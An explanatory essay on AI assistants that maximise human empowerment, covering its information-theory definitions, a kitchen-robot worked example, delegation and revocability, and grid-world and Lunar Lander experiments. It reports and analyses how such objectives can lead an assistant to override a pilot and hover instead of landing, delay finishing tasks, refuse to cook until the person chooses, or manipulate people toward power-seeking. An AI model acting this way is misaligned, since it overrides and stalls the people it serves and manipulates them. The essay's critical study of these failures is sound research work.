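# Delegation and retained control when an AI assistant maximises human empowerment

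## What does it mean for an assistant to maximise a person's control?

An AI assistant only partly knows the wishes of the person it acts for. In most research on assistance, the assistant estimates what the person wants and then brings it about. In another line of research, the assistant instead tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the person's own actions could change what happens next, and leaves the choice among the possible outcomes to the person.

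Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), illustrate the contrast with a person who wants to reach the far end of a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects so that the person can walk through, or it could carry the person. The person gets there either way, but is the main actor only when the robot clears the path. Du and colleagues set out to build that kind of assistant, though they grant that carrying the person may be the better help in some circumstances.

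### Counting influence in bits

Empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. The starting point there is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something before one observes it. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of $S$, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains once $A$ is known. Let $A$ be the position of a light switch and $S$ the state of the lamp. If someone sets the switch by tossing a coin and the lamp always matches it, the mutual information is one bit. If the lamp flickers on and off regardless of the switch, the mutual information is zero. If the lamp matches the switch nine times out of ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

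Now suppose the lamp works perfectly but the person always leaves the switch up. The lamp is always on, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero, even though the person could turn the lamp off at any moment. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the person's habits. It is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce, which is one bit for the working switch.

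In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel of this kind. Actions go in at one end and their perceptible effects come out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n})$$

$A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses $n$ steps later, and the maximum is taken over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately tied the definition to perception. A patient may be able to make a particular neuron fire, and a neurosurgeon may notice this, but if the patient never perceives the result, they don't know they have this control and the measure excludes it. Work on assistants usually replaces the sensor reading with the later state of the world. The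 designer also has to choose $n$, the number of steps to look ahead.

Empowerment originally had a biological purpose. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity to cover sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account, all of which widen what an agent can do next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even with no bottle in sight. Empowerment measures what the agent could do. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is used to score a situation, not to predict how the agent will behave.

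When each action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to a count. Knowing the action then leaves no doubt about the result, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(S)$. Entropy is highest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. With $k$ of them, each has probability $1/k$, and

$$\mathfrak{E} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k} \log_2 \frac{1}{k} = \log_2 k.$$

A person who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and one who faces a single outcome has none. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit, so going from one to two adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. An extra option adds nothing if it leads to the same outcome as another. Du and colleagues give the example of a person in front of four doors, A to D, where A is too small to fit through and D leads to the same place as C. If a robot opens B and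 C, the person can choose between two destinations and has one bit of empowerment, the same amount as if the robot had opened all four doors.

Clearing the boxes from the hallway lets the person reach every spot beyond them. If the robot instead carries the person to a destination it chose and ignores whatever they do on the way, their actions don't affect where they end up, so their empowerment during that trip is zero.

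To turn the measure into a goal for an assistant, a designer has to keep two choices apart. For any given behaviour of the assistant, one computes the most influence the *person's* actions could have. The assistant then looks for the behaviour that makes this number large. Du and colleagues do it by adding a term to the assistant's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

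The original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ fixes how much weight the person's empowerment gets against them.

### What a person could do and what they tend to do

Someone who always leaves the switch up has one bit of empowerment and never uses it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, built an assistant around the influence that people do use. They call the quantity effective empowerment:

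$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a_t^H ; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The symbols $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ describe how the human and the robot tend to act. The human's action at time $t$ is $a_t^H$, the current state is $s_t$, and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead that later state tends to be and how much later moments count in the sum. Unlike ordinary empowerment, which takes a maximum over the human's actions, this definition computes the mutual information from how the human actually behaves, given how the robot behaves.

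Part of the motive is practical, since an assistant can observe a person's behaviour but has no samples of ideal behaviour that would exploit every option. Myers and colleagues also want the assistant to help people reach the states they are heading for rather than every possible state. For example, unlocking a dozen side rooms that nobody would enter raises empowerment considerably but doesn't change effective empowerment.

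Effective empowerment roughly measures the control a person exercises, as opposed to the most they could exercise. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cautions that measures of this kind register *variation* in a person's actions that affects the world. Somebody who walks to the kitchen every time, because they want to be there, controls their destination completely in the ordinary sense but contributes zero bits. They would contribute more if they wanted different things on different occasions or acted at random.

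### Why not work out what the person wants?

The usual alternative is goal inference, where the assistant estimates the person's goal and acts to achieve it. Researchers often model this as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward but only the human knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a version in which the robot assigns a probability to each candidate goal and revises the probabilities after every action the human takes.

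The robot can fail to help when its estimate of the person's goal is wrong. In the door example, the person wants to go through C, but the robot concludes that they want B and leaves C shut. If it opened both doors, it wouldn't need to guess. According to Du and colleagues, the estimate can be wrong because people don't act as the robot's model predicts, or because their true goal isn't on the robot's list.

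Programmers now face the same problem daily when they accept a large block of code from an assistant and then have to repair the one part that rested on a mistaken assumption. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, want an assistant that writes the predictable parts and hands back control when a real decision comes up. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) documents similar guessing by agents that manage software infrastructure. When an instruction did not specify what to act on, the agents picked a plausible object from the context and went ahead without confirming the choice. An agent could ask, but Ellis and colleagues argue that questions interrupt people and can become a burden.

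In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid learning people's actual goals because goals change and behaviour may not be enough to identify them. They instead measure goal-attainment power, which is based on how many possible goals a person could reliably reach. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants can disempower people in the everyday sense of the word. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may make systems more likely to do this.

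Goal inference can still work. In simulations by Du and colleagues, it outperformed empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. A long list is also less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020, because *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to an environment with around $10^{400}$ possible goals. A wrong model of the person is harder to fix, because adding more candidate goals does not correct it.

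Whether empowerment is a safe substitute is another matter, since people mostly want control for the sake of what they can get with it. Myers and colleagues prove a link between the two. Let $J$ be the average reward the person obtains across all the goals they might have, and $\beta$ a number for how reliably they choose the better action. For long enough horizons,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e} \, J,$$

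so high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof needs the person to be able to reach every state eventually. It also needs their possible rewards to be spread evenly over all states of the world, and that is a lot to assume. People care whether a room is clean and hardly ever about the position of each speck of dust.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how maximising empowerment can go wrong when a person has few goals. Their example has four goals, seven switches that are irrelevant to those goals, and three time steps. A robot can either let the person operate the switches but block the goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal. If the switches work, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven, or leave them alone), which gives three bits per step and nine bits in total. If the goals are reachable, there are only 13 distinguishable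 courses of events, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore lets the person operate the switches and blocks all four goals.

Effective empowerment does better here. Someone pursuing one of the four goals has no reason to touch the switches, so their realised influence is zero bits with the switchboard and two bits with the goals available. But if somebody shuffles an interface's key bindings, effective empowerment can miss the problem, because the mutual information between each command and its result stays the same even though every command now does the wrong thing. Neither quantity's definition refers to what the person was trying to do, so an assistant can use them without guessing the person's goal, but a high score doesn't prove that the assistant helped.

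### What a person hands over

The person in the hallway has wanted to walk, but people often prefer to have a task done for them and stop thinking about it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also counts responsibility for the outcome as part of what is transferred. How much control a person gives up depends on which part of the task they delegate.

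A person can delegate only the execution of a task. If they tell a robot, "Carry me along the left wall to the last door", it only has to lift and walk. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) calls this pure executive delegation, because the client has already specified every action.

A person who tells an assistant "Get me to the last door" also lets it choose how to do so. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this open delegation and point out that it always includes delegating some thinking, since the agent has to search for a plan and sometimes decide between several.

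A person can also let the assistant choose the goal, for example by saying "Take me wherever you think I should be." No one can then check the result against a stated goal. Helpers sometimes come close to choosing the goal uninvited. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call hyper-critical help, an agent takes up interests that the client had not considered and does not carry out the task as the client set it.

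The boundaries are not sharp. A client rarely has enough local, up-to-date knowledge to specify everything, so even the most obedient agent has to adapt its movements as it goes. Vague instructions give it more discretion, and a user who forgets to name the target accidentally delegates part of the end. Some ends are hard to state in advance. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, where success is a matter of taste and a person typically has to keep judging the drafts as they come in.

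The client can also check the result themselves, delegate the checking to the agent or a third party, or leave the result unchecked. A client who delegates both the means and the checking may not learn that the task went wrong.

### Whether the person can take it back

Retained control is a person's continuing ability to determine or change the outcome of a delegated task while it is under way. Two people can delegate the same task and retain very different amounts of control. If a robot carrying a passenger will set them down on request, the passenger has made a *revocable* delegation, one they can stop or change before the result is final, even if they left the route and destination to the robot. By contrast, a person who dictates an email word for word and delegates only the sending may be unable to recall it a second later. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email, executing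 a trade and deleting a database among the irreversible tasks, which they think call for stricter safeguards than drafting an email or flagging a database entry.

The right to stop an agent gives a person little control if they have no opportunity to use it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that agents which keep working without input at each step leave users fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. Habit and office politics can also discourage people from intervening. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, requires that a team be able to give work back to a human without friction or stigma, on the grounds that organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more and more. Revocability therefore varies with how fast the agent acts and whether anybody is watching.

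An empowerment objective treats having fewer options as a loss, but people often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. The family would not want an assistant to stand in their way. Asking to be carried down the hallway is a much smaller decision of the same kind. Du and colleagues leave the question of how much autonomy different people need to sociology, philosophy and psychology, but a control-maximising assistant still has to decide what to do when someone asks to be carried.

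## When does maximising control conflict with handing over a task?

To illustrate the conflict, suppose a person shares a kitchen with a robot, and dinner can be soup, curry, pasta or an omelette. The person wants each dish equally often. For now, the only outcome that counts is which dish is served. How much control the person has over that outcome depends on how they and the robot divide the work.

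### Five ways to get dinner

If the person cooks, they can put any of the four dishes on the table, so they have $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of control, the maximum for an outcome with four possibilities. Empowerment (the most influence the person's actions could have) and effective empowerment (the influence of what they actually tend to do) are equal here because the person makes all four dishes equally often.

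Now suppose the robot uses the weather and the day of the week to guess which dish the person wants, and it guesses right 90% of the time. Nothing the person does this evening changes what it cooks, so the mutual information between their actions and the dish is zero. It would still be zero if the robot guessed right 99% of the time. The dish does depend on the person's wish. If the wrong guesses fall evenly on the other three dishes, the mutual information between wish and dish is about 1.37 bits. But neither form of empowerment includes the wish, because it isn't an action.

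A robot that obeys a spoken order gives the person 2 bits again, just as if they had cooked. If it mishears 10% of orders and the errors fall evenly on the other three dishes, the capacity is

$$2 - \left(0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{3}{0.1}\right) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

The person now gets the dish they want on 90% of evenings, as with the guessing robot, but taking orders scores 1.37 bits instead of zero. Even a robot that misheard half of all orders would score about 0.21 bits, so by this measure it is better than an excellent guesser, including for a person who would rather not be asked.

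If the person answers "you choose" every evening, their action never varies, so it carries no information about the dish and their effective empowerment is zero. Their capacity is still 2 bits, because the robot would have made any dish they named. Capacity is a property of the agent's equipment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv call the "actuation channel" in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), so it can overstate how much control a person has. Heitzig and Potham object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that it ignores bounded rationality, the limits on what people can work out. If the robot took orders only in Finnish, a person who knew no Finnish would still have a capacity of 2 bits.

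Most people delegate only on some evenings. Suppose a person names a dish half the time, evenly across the four, and says "you choose" the other half. If the robot then picks at random, effective empowerment is 1 bit. If it always makes curry, "you choose" becomes a second way of ordering curry, and effective empowerment rises to about 1.55 bits. For any fixed pattern of human behaviour, some arrangement that gives each action one certain result maximises mutual information. A robot that maximises effective empowerment therefore has a reason to answer every "you choose" with the same dish.

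With a person who *always* says "you choose", effective empowerment gives the robot no reason to prefer one dish to another, since all of them score zero. The robot could raise the score only by changing the person's habit, for example by refusing to cook until they name something. Ellis and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the person's action,

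$$I(A;S) \leq H(A),$$

so a predictable action carries little empowerment. This is why their coding assistant takes over the predictable steps. A kitchen robot built on that principle would simply stop asking. It would still need some other basis for choosing the dish. The inequality also runs in one direction only: a person who hums random tunes while they wait produces plenty of entropy and has no effect on dinner.

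Finally, the robot could read the wish from the person's behaviour. For example, it might watch which of four cupboards they open on coming home and cook the matching dish. The cupboards then work like four order buttons. Whether or not the person knows what the robot is doing, they have 2 bits of capacity, and 2 bits of effective empowerment if they open the cupboards equally often. Yet someone who opens the spice cupboard just to put a jar away gets curry. Restricting the measure to outcomes the person can perceive doesn't solve this, because they see the curry even though they may not know that opening the cupboard caused it. A robot that acted on such cues only some of the time would leave them with less than 2 bits, but with more than the guessing robot does.

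The table assumes that the cupboard matches the person's wish on 70% of evenings.

| Arrangement | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Evenings with the wanted dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person cooks | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| The robot guesses | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| The robot obeys a spoken order | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| The robot mishears 10% of orders | 1.37 | 1.37 | 90% |
| The person always says "you choose" | 2 | 0 | Depends on the robot |
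| The robot goes by the cupboards | 2 | 2 | 70% |

The person usually gets the right dinner from the robot that guesses, even though it gives them no control. The robot that watches the cupboards gives them full control in theory, but they get the wrong dinner three nights in ten.

### What counts as the person's action

These figures count speaking and opening cupboards as actions, but a designer could choose differently. If only physical work counts, the person has control only when they cook, so a robot that maximises their control should leave the cooking to them. If orders also count, the person can hand over the cooking without losing control, provided the robot hears them well. The conflict then begins when they also hand over the choice of dish.

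Designers of working systems also have to choose which of a person's actions count towards empowerment. Ellis and colleagues model a programmer who can type text, accept or reject a suggestion, or finish the program, but their estimate of empowerment covers only the next piece of text the programmer types. Accepting a long suggestion therefore adds nothing to the estimate, even though it may determine more of the program than any keystroke.

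Silence is another borderline action. Suppose the guessing robot announces its guess and the person corrects it only when it is wrong, so they always get the dish they want. Their capacity is back to 2 bits, since they could have asked for anything. But if the robot guesses correctly 90% of the time, their effective empowerment is only about 0.63 bits, because on most evenings they predictably say nothing. Effective empowerment falls to about 0.1 bits if the robot's accuracy improves to 99%, and rises to 2 bits if it guesses at random. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to guess badly and let the person correct it.

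The definition of the outcome matters as much. If the outcome includes whether the food is salty or mild, a person who cooks can reach eight outcomes and has 3 bits, while a person whose robot always salts to the same recipe has only 2. Delegating the cooking now loses the person one bit. But suppose the outcome also includes how the person spends the hour before dinner, and a person who isn't cooking can spend it in any of four ways. Ordering then gives them 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits, against 3 for cooking, so the robot should now get them to leave the cooking to it. Whether maximising control favours delegation can therefore depend on which details the designer thought to include.

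### The incentive to delay

Until the robot serves dinner, the person can still change the order. Suppose the order stays open for $n$ steps, the person has 2 bits of capacity at each step, and the robot adds these up with a discount factor of 0.9:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} 0.9^t \times 2 = 20\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

An order scores 2 bits if it stays open for one step, about 8.2 if it stays open for five, and 20 if it stays open forever. Once dinner is served, the order provides no more control, so a robot that maximises this sum scores lower if it finishes the task. Similarly, a simulated copilot built by Du and colleagues hovered instead of letting its pilot land.

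The penalty remains even if the person will get to choose another dinner. If they spend one step eating, with no control over the dish, and then get a fresh choice, prompt service scores 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, for a total of about 10.5 bits, still well short of 20. Hunger might remove the penalty, because a person who never eats can soon do very little. A robot that looked far enough ahead, and counted everything the person could do, would find that withholding dinner lowered the total. Delaying many small tasks has no such consequence. If somebody asks an assistant to pick a birthday card, leaving the choice open another hour affects almost nothing in their later life.

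The 8.2 bits are not a measure of how much the person can influence one dinner. They come from measuring capacity afresh at every step, as though each moment brought a different dish. By the chain rule of information theory, a series of orders can't carry more information about a single dish than the dish's own entropy:

$$I(A_1, \ldots, A_n; S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_t; S \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}) \leq H(S) \leq 2 \text{ bits}$$

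If each new order replaces the previous one and is independent of it, only the last order affects dinner. After five steps, the discounted total is $0.9^4 \times 2$, or about 1.3 bits, compared with 2 bits for serving immediately. If the objective is effective empowerment over the final dish alone, the robot should therefore serve immediately.

Effective empowerment as Myers and colleagues define it is less clear-cut, because they draw the later state from any future moment, not just the end of the task. If a half-made sauce counts as a state, each change of order has an effect that counts towards empowerment, and the incentive to delay can return. A designer can't tell whether an assistant will delay just from knowing that it maximises control, because that depends on whether the measure counts options that stay open or influence over a finished result.

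### Does control lead to what people want?

A defender of empowerment could accept this arithmetic and reply that control is useful for almost any purpose, so an assistant that maximises it will leave people better off on average. The main formal support for this reply is the bound that Myers and colleagues present as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. For long enough horizons, it puts a floor under the person's average reward $J$:

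$$J \geq \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is again effective empowerment, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses the better action.

The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, so the direct effect of any single action disappears over a long enough horizon. Today's action still carries information about the distant future, but only because it reveals the person's goal, which will continue to guide what they do. Their actions therefore can't give an observer more information about the distant future than about the goal.

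The person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value to them. If all the actions serve the goal about equally well, the choice is close to random and reveals little about the goal. Actions can therefore reveal a lot about the goal only when some are distinctly better than others. The person tends to choose the better ones, which puts a lower bound on their reward.

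The floor on a person's average reward, $J$, is lower when they choose more reliably (higher $\beta$). The proof scales $J$ from 0 to 1. Two bits of effective empowerment are about 1.39 nats, the unit the formula uses, so the floor is roughly $3.2/\beta$. That is 0.32 when $\beta = 10$ and 0.03 when $\beta = 100$. A very reliable chooser reveals their goal even when little depends on the choice, so their influence is weaker evidence that they are gaining much.

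The inequality sets only a guaranteed minimum, which limits what it can show about delegation. The person with the guessing robot has no effective empowerment, so their guaranteed minimum is zero, but they still get the dish they want on 90% of evenings. The theorem therefore doesn't show that handing over a task makes someone worse off, or that an arrangement with more control is better than one with less.

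The proof also counts an action as influence when it only *predicts* the outcome. Suppose the person owns four aprons and always puts on the red one before making curry, the green one before making soup, and so on. The apron predicts the dish, so it carries 2 bits of information about dinner, even though wearing a different one would not change the dish. Because the proof conditions on everything the person has done so far, the cooking adds no information once the apron is on, and the choice of apron counts as all of the person's influence over dinner.

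The proof's assumptions fit delegation poorly. One is that everyone can reach every state. This is reasonable for dinner, since a person who missed the soup today can have it tomorrow, but it is false for sending an email or deciding to have a child, because neither can be undone. The proof's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the decisions where a person most needs to be able to close off options.

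It is also unrealistic to assume that possible rewards in a kitchen are spread evenly over all states. Myers and colleagues note that the argument works for other distributions too, but that it then generally needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. Someone has to specify which states those are, and an assistant that learns this is doing some of the goal inference that maximising empowerment was meant to avoid.

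The appendix defines each reward as a function $R: \mathcal{S} \to \mathbb{R}$ from states of the world to numbers, with no term for what the person did to reach a state. A person who spends an hour chopping onions therefore receives the same reward as one who asks the assistant for curry, if both end up with the same curry. The reward leaves out the effort saved, which is often the whole reason for delegating.

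Adding tiredness to the description of the state doesn't make the objective account for effort if rewards are spread evenly, because some possible people want to be exhausted just as much as others want to be rested, and on average the two cancel out. The objective needs a separate penalty for effort. The theorem doesn't solve the problem of delay either, because it concerns the limit of a very long horizon, where waiting another hour for dinner makes almost no difference.

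### The argument from long-term values

Jacob Cannell makes a broader and less formal case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the LessWrong forum. His case rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as money, health and knowledge. If so, a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of their values.

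Cannell holds that at least one of four claims must be true:

- Goals do not converge on empowerment in realistic environments.
- Empowerment is not a useful motive for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.
- Such an AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it pursues.

He finds the first three claims implausible and accepts the fourth. But the list omits the possibility that an altruistic AI would pursue people's happiness or carry out their requests, in which case all four claims could be false.

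Cannell wants an approximation of channel capacity restricted to what an agent could realistically achieve. Under the literal measure, anybody would already count as controlling billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, because some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give them access to it. He also responds to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it. He argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge, and that empowerment estimates the path they share.

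Maximising control causes trouble when people want to use what they have accumulated. In the discussion under the essay, Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would aim for a person to gather resources and never spend them. Steven Byrnes agreed and added that it would also aim for the person to *want* that. Cannell conceded much of this, replying that a long-term outlook does favour saving over spending and that his proposal means "giving up short term utility for long term utility". He suggested that the AI could discount the future at the rate people do, though taking this too far would undo the convergence that the argument relies on. Alternatively, it could use a learned model of human values for the short term and keep empowerment for the long term.

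The second repair is sensible, but it leaves empowerment little role in delegation, because most of the jobs people hand to an assistant, like cooking dinner, are short-term. For tonight's meal, a robot built to Cannell's revised design would use goal inference to estimate what the person wants, then cook it. Empowerment would matter only for lasting effects, such as whether the person can still cook for themselves in ten years.

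The revised design also needs a boundary between the short term and the long term, and Stephen Zhao, another commenter, doubts that one can be set easily. He argues that the assistant is short-sighted if the cutoff is too short, never lets the person spend their money if it is too long, and behaves oddly near the boundary whatever fixed number of days is chosen. Zhao's more basic objection is that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept the consequences, even when doing so reduces their empowerment. For example, an assistant that kept everyone's options open would obstruct tourists who want to board a submarine that goes deep into the ocean and protesters who want to be tied to a tree.

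Byrnes was also worried about manipulation. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, which would be good, or brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, which would be bad. Either might make the person more effective from Tuesday onwards, and he didn't see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish between them. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would do better to generate the wealth itself. That reply is about the relative efficiency of the two methods, and it doesn't show that the objective rules out manipulation. In his own essay, Cannell grants that using "some clever words" to influence people towards greater empowerment would be an easy gain. The kitchen robot has a modest version of the same incentive, since talking the person out of saying "you choose" would raise their effective empowerment.

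Byrnes and Cannell also discussed whether people value things like fun only because they lead to empowerment. Byrnes thinks people want fun for its own sake, even if the desire evolved for other reasons. Cannell mostly accepted that evolution gave people separate drives that approximate empowerment rather than a single drive for empowerment itself, which supports Byrnes's view. A person who lets an assistant handle dinner so they can enjoy the evening may be getting what they want, even if they end up with no more options than before.

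Zhao considers an assistant with two modes, one that empowers the person and one that infers their goal and helps them reach it. A higher-level module would switch between the two when it detected that the person meant to commit to something. Zhao expects this to create new problems. In the kitchen, the module would have to work out whether "you choose" expresses a settled decision or indifference, and it couldn't use the person's empowerment to tell, because that is the same in both cases.

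## How have empowerment-based assistants behaved in experiments?

Researchers have built assistants with objectives similar to the imaginary kitchen robot's and tested them, mostly on simulated people. Nobody in these experiments asked an assistant to take over a whole task, so the evidence on delegation is indirect. Some of it comes from a simulated pilot that does nothing, and some from how the assistants acted when a person held back. The results also depend on which actions the designers made available. For example, an experiment can't show whether a robot would carry someone if the robot has no way to do so.

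### Clearing a path on a grid

In 2020 Du and colleagues put a simulated person on a small grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The person heads straight for a goal square. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move any block to an adjacent free square. The trial counts as a failure if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

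The program measured empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves, counting the different arrangements of person and blocks they led to, and taking the logarithm of that count. A second assistant, used for comparison, relied on goal inference. Its list of candidate goals contained either every square or just two, and in some trials the two-square list left out the true goal.

The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps in successful trials.

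| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

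The empowerment assistant never failed, but a person starting from the centre needed nearly twice as many steps with it as with an assistant given a short, correct list of goals. This is presumably because the empowerment assistant opened up space regardless of where the person was heading.

Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block onto it. The person then stopped next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so the trial timed out. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at this point would break the deadlock, because moving the block would give the person somewhere to go.

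Someone who wanted the assistant to do everything would create much the same deadlock from the start. If they sat down and waited, the goal-inference assistant would have no movements to learn from. The empowerment assistant would still clear the blocks, since its score depends on where the person could go, but it would then have no reason to do more. The person would be free to walk anywhere but would still be sitting in the same place, because neither assistant could carry them.

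### A copilot that would not land

For their second experiment, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft at a site marked by two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program could change a player's command only when it rated that command worse than the best available one by more than a set margin. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 actions, but not the location of the landing site.

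Both versions of the copilot earned a reward for landing successfully at the site, and one also earned a small bonus for empowerment. The experiment therefore tested adding empowerment to an ordinary goal, not replacing that goal with it.

Channel capacity takes too long to compute while somebody is playing, so the bonus used a rough substitute. The program simulated ten random flights from the craft's current state and measured how widely their end points were spread. This shows how freely the craft could move, but it doesn't check whether the copilot would let the player's commands through, so a steady craft in mid-air scores well no matter who is flying it.

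Du and colleagues first tested the copilots on simulated pilots. They began with a program that could see the landing site and landed 58.2% of the time without help, then handicapped it in four ways. The table shows the percentage of successful landings with the copilot that worked best for each pilot.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
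| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The pilot that does nothing is the closest any of these experiments came to full delegation. The empowerment bonus raised its success rate from 5.9% to 9.7%, so a small weight on control did not stop the copilot from landing alone. The copilot still failed about nine times out of ten, probably largely because the landing site changed from game to game and the copilot could not tell where it was from empty commands. A person who hands over a landing would normally say where to land, so this result is closer to delegation without a stated goal.

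Twenty people then played the game. Each played 25 practice rounds alone and 50 rounds with each copilot, which kept learning as they played. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots and didn't tell the players how they differed. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot.

Players' comments suggest that the bonus helped by making the copilot slow and steady the craft. This gave players less control over the side thrusters but made it easier to steer towards the site. The ordinary copilot was less consistent. In one flight, it swung the craft left while the player was trying to go right.

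The survey answers on control are less clear. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), players gave the empowerment copilot 4.7 for leaving them sufficient control, against 3.6 for the ordinary one. For "often overrode useful controls from me", the scores were 4.5 and 5.35. Both differences favour the empowerment copilot, but neither is statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The 4.5 is above the midpoint of the scale, so players leaned towards agreeing that the empowerment copilot often overrode useful controls. The only clear difference was that players rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55).

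When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and it could prevent landing. It hovered because the bonus rewarded keeping options open, and a craft on the ground has nowhere left to go. It probably overrode the pilot because the rough measure of empowerment rewarded a manoeuvrable craft whether or not the copilot obeyed. Even a player who wanted the copilot to take over would have been poorly served, since it could take the controls without landing the craft.

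A more exact measure would not necessarily fix this. In randomly generated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with goal-attainment power and with a measure of how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The scores tended to rise and fall together, but the same state scored highest only about half the time. An assistant that steers a person to where they have the most influence can therefore steer them away from where they could best get what they want.

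### Following the cook's lead

Counting possible end states works on a small grid but is impractical in a larger world. In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the count with a learned estimate of effective empowerment, which is how much influence people have through the actions they actually tend to take.

The method trains two predictors on records of the human and the robot acting together. One scores how well a later state fits the current state, the robot's action and the human's action. The other has to manage without the human's action. During training, both see the state that really followed mixed in with states from other moments, and they learn to give the real one a higher score. The difference between their scores then estimates

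$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)},$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s^+$ the later one, and $a^R$ and $a^H$ the robot's and the human's actions. Suppose a pot of soup is four times as likely to appear once one knows that the human has just picked up an onion. If the soup does appear, the ratio is four and the robot's reward is two bits. Averaged over many moments, this reward gives the mutual information between the human's actions and later states. The robot needs no list of goals, but it does need to see what the human is doing.

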